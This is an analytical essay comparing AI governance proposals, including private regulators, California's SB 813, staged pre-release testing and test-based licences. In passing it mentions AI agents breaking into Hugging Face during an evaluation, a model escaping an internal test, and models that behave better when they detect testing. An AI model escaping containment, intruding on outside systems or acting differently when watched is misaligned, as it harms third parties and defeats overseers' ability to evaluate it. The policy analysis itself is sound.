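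This answer works well for fraud. If two regulators each oversee 100,000 payments, and fraud gets through in 0.1% of payments at one and 0.5% at the other, the government will see about 100 cases against 500. The answer is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee three developers for five years, and each developer has a 1% yearly chance of disaster under the strict regulator and 5% under the lenient one. The lenient regulator's developers have a 46% chance of going all five years without a disaster, so the government would often have no grounds to revoke that regulator's licence.

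Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work everywhere. These markets seem best suited to the many companies that use AI for lending, hiring or driving. Frontier developers are so few that each private regulator might have only one or two clients, and losing one could put the regulator out of business.

### Opt-in private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people do with its models.

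The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal test and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would presumably have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawmakers could also end the protection, or weaken it to a presumption of reasonable care, for incidents that cause more than a set amount of damage, such as $500 million.

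Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to handle misuse of a technology as general as AI. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. Under a system of lawsuits, juries without technical knowledge would write the first rules for AI, one unusual case at a time. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims.

The protection is worth most to developers that expect the most lawsuits. Suppose the safe developer from the earlier example expects misuse claims of 10 a year and would have to spend 8 to meet a private body's standards, while the risky one expects claims of 50 and would have to spend 30. Both join, but the risky developer gains 20 and the safe one only 2.

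Attracting the risky developer would be a success if the 30 it spent made it safer. But if a lenient body certified everyone for 3 and changed nothing, the risky developer would gain 47 and the victims of misuse would lose their compensation.

Ball tries to prevent this with a collective punishment. If the commission finds that a private body was negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and all the developers it certified lose their protection. In theory, a careful developer will then avoid a lenient body because another client's conduct could lead to the loss of its own protection.

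In the example, the lenient body saves the risky developer 27 a year compared with the strict one. Suppose the commission revokes the lenient body's licence after any disaster at the risky developer, and the developer then goes unprotected for a year. The expected cost to the risky developer is 5% of 50, or 2.5, which is far too little to deter it. The safe developer saves 5 and risks losing only 0.5, so it has no reason to leave either. But if revocation also removed protection for the disaster that prompted it, the risky developer would expect to pay another 50 a year, and the strict body would be cheaper for it. A law based on Ball's proposal would need to make clear whether revocation has this effect.

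Collective punishment could also backfire. If every leading developer used the same lenient body, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct, and a commission might well hesitate to use it. Developers would then be safer using the same body as their competitors.

### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813, which created the voluntary tier of auditors, started out close to Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) summarised it as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private organisation approved by the attorney general had certified the model. The legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), described a weaker protection. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model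 had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could produce evidence that it hadn't.

Amendments removed the presumption. By January 2026, according to the California Legislature, the bill would have a state commission choose the private organisations, now called independent verification organisations. The June version added two levels of standard, one for complying with the law and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records support from AI safety groups and opposition from technology trade associations.

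The advanced standard might have helped to tell developers apart, since a certificate showing that a model went well beyond the law is more informative than one showing that it complied. The final text contains neither the two standards nor the commission.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Its supporters call it the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The bill gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating organisations and the procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It may therefore be some time before there is evidence about which developers use the designated organisations.

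Developers that use a designated organisation get no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This small reward may attract better developers than immunity would, because a careful developer gets a favourable report to show a court, while a careless one risks paying for a document that its opponents can use. But it may also attract hardly anyone. The wording refers only to whether an audit took place, so its effect will depend largely on whether courts look closely at the auditor's findings.

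The law deals with lenient auditors mainly through rules on independence. An organisation can charge market rates to the developer it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation can still hope for repeat business, and a developer can choose the one it expects to be most lenient. The state can suspend or end an organisation's designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or failure to follow appropriate standards. Certified developers have no special protection to lose, so Ball's collective punishment isn't possible.

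Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards compulsory checks. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the most powerful models to be tested by independent bodies that could block their release, much as regulators do for aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying plan would give evaluators its unredacted risk reports and its most capable models, and require them to publish a review. A risky developer couldn't opt out of such a law. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the plan as having each developer engage its own evaluator, so a developer could still look for a lenient one.

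### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues consider the case where neither the developer nor the regulator knows how dangerous a new model is. They propose a compulsory rule with two stages. First, the regulator either allows full release or limits the model to a set number of test users. It then uses the test results to decide whether the developer can release the model widely or must withdraw it.

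Their model has one developer and N people. Let v be the product's value to a user, minus any expected harm to that user, and let e be the expected harm that each additional user does to every person. Each additional user also does the developer expected harm equal to a share χ of e. The developer will release the product if v > χe, but release benefits society only if v > (N + χ)e.

Suppose v is 100, N is 1,000, χ is 1 and e is 0.2. The developer weighs a gain of 100 per user against a harm of 0.2 and releases the product. Society gains 100 per user but loses about 200.

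Making the developer pay for the harm afterwards would solve this if everybody agreed on e. But if the developer thinks e is 0.05, it expects to pay only 50 per user and still releases the product. The developer believes its estimate, so no menu could persuade it to reveal the true figure. An upfront tax based on the regulator's own estimate can stop a harmful full release, but it generally leads to a test of the wrong size because developers with different beliefs respond differently to the same tax. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, they would exaggerate their pessimism to pay less.

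A limit on the number of users works regardless of what the developer believes. The best limit balances the harm that test users might do against the chance of learning something. In the model, a test with m users reveals the risk with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain and α is less than 1, so each additional user raises the probability by less than the one before. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, then 100 users give a 10% chance and 2,500 give a 50% chance.

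The main result is that the two-stage rule achieves the best outcome for society even though the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. The rule still works when the developer has limited assets, because the regulator acts before the harm occurs. The result assumes that the regulator's estimates are the right ones to use, that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, that everyone sees the test results, and that the regulator can reverse a release. If a release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator must decide whether to allow it using only what it already knows.

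The first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself, and recommended combining cheap tests with liability. The March 2025 version replaced liability with approval based on test results. The case for testing therefore looks fairly robust, but the case against liability seems to depend more on the details of the model.

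Guerreiro and colleagues say their test isn't meant to screen developers by type. They accept that charging developers for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce the damages. Fryer's menu depends on roughly those conditions. The two-stage rule works better if developers are themselves uncertain or overconfident.

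The rule's weakest assumption for frontier AI is that harm during the test grows with the number of users. That is reasonable for a chatbot that spreads false information, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before limits on customers were relevant. A regulator would also need security rules for the test itself.

### Licences that depend on test results

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can test a model but cannot see its weights or training data. The regulator offers a set of licences. A developer pays an entry fee, chooses a licence and earns an amount that depends on the model's test results, up to a maximum. The aim is that every developer that breaks the rules expects to earn no more than the fee, and every compliant one expects to earn more.

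Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence lets a developer earn 100 if its model passes a test. A non-compliant developer with a 10% chance of passing expects to earn 10, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. A compliant developer with an 80% chance expects to earn 80, so it joins.

The practical version works like a series of bets. Suppose the rules require a model to answer more than 90% of questions correctly. A developer might choose a bet under which each correct answer raises the value of its licence by about 5.6% and each wrong answer halves it. A licence that starts at 15 ends up worth about 80 if the model gets 95 out of 100 questions right, but only about 2 if it gets 90 right. If a model is right exactly 90% of the time, its developer gains nothing on average from each bet and so has no reason to pay the fee.

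Singh and colleagues tested the approach on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn the shortcut of classifying birds by their background. With a fee of 15 and earnings capped at 250, a model trained to avoid this shortcut earned the maximum, while an ordinary model earned less than the fee.

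By the main theorem, perfect separation is possible only if the set of non-compliant test behaviours is closed and convex, which means roughly that mixing two non-compliant behaviours can never produce a compliant one. Otherwise a developer could alternate between two non-compliant models and obtain a licence without improving either.

A 2024 Chinese technical document described by Hadfield and Clark appears to fail this condition. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the questions it should answer. Suppose one model refuses 94% of the first group and none of the second, and another refuses 100% and 8%. Each breaks one limit, but a developer that sent half of each group to each model would have refusal rates of 97% and 4%, and would meet both. Under the theorem, no set of licences could then admit every compliant developer and keep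 out every non-compliant one, though one could argue that this combination deserves to pass.

Developers still sort themselves under this approach, by deciding whether to pay the fee and which licence to take. But it depends less on their self-knowledge than Fryer's menu does. An overconfident developer that joins will usually do badly in the tests and lose its fee, whereas on Fryer's liability track its mistake might become clear only after a disaster.

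The approach assumes that the regulator can control how much a developer earns and that the developer understands its chances well enough to bet sensibly. Like the two-stage rule, it also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. A model that behaves better when it notices a test could earn its developer the maximum licence while remaining dangerous. Both approaches would also need tests that can detect rare disasters, which would be much harder to write than a few hundred questions about birds.
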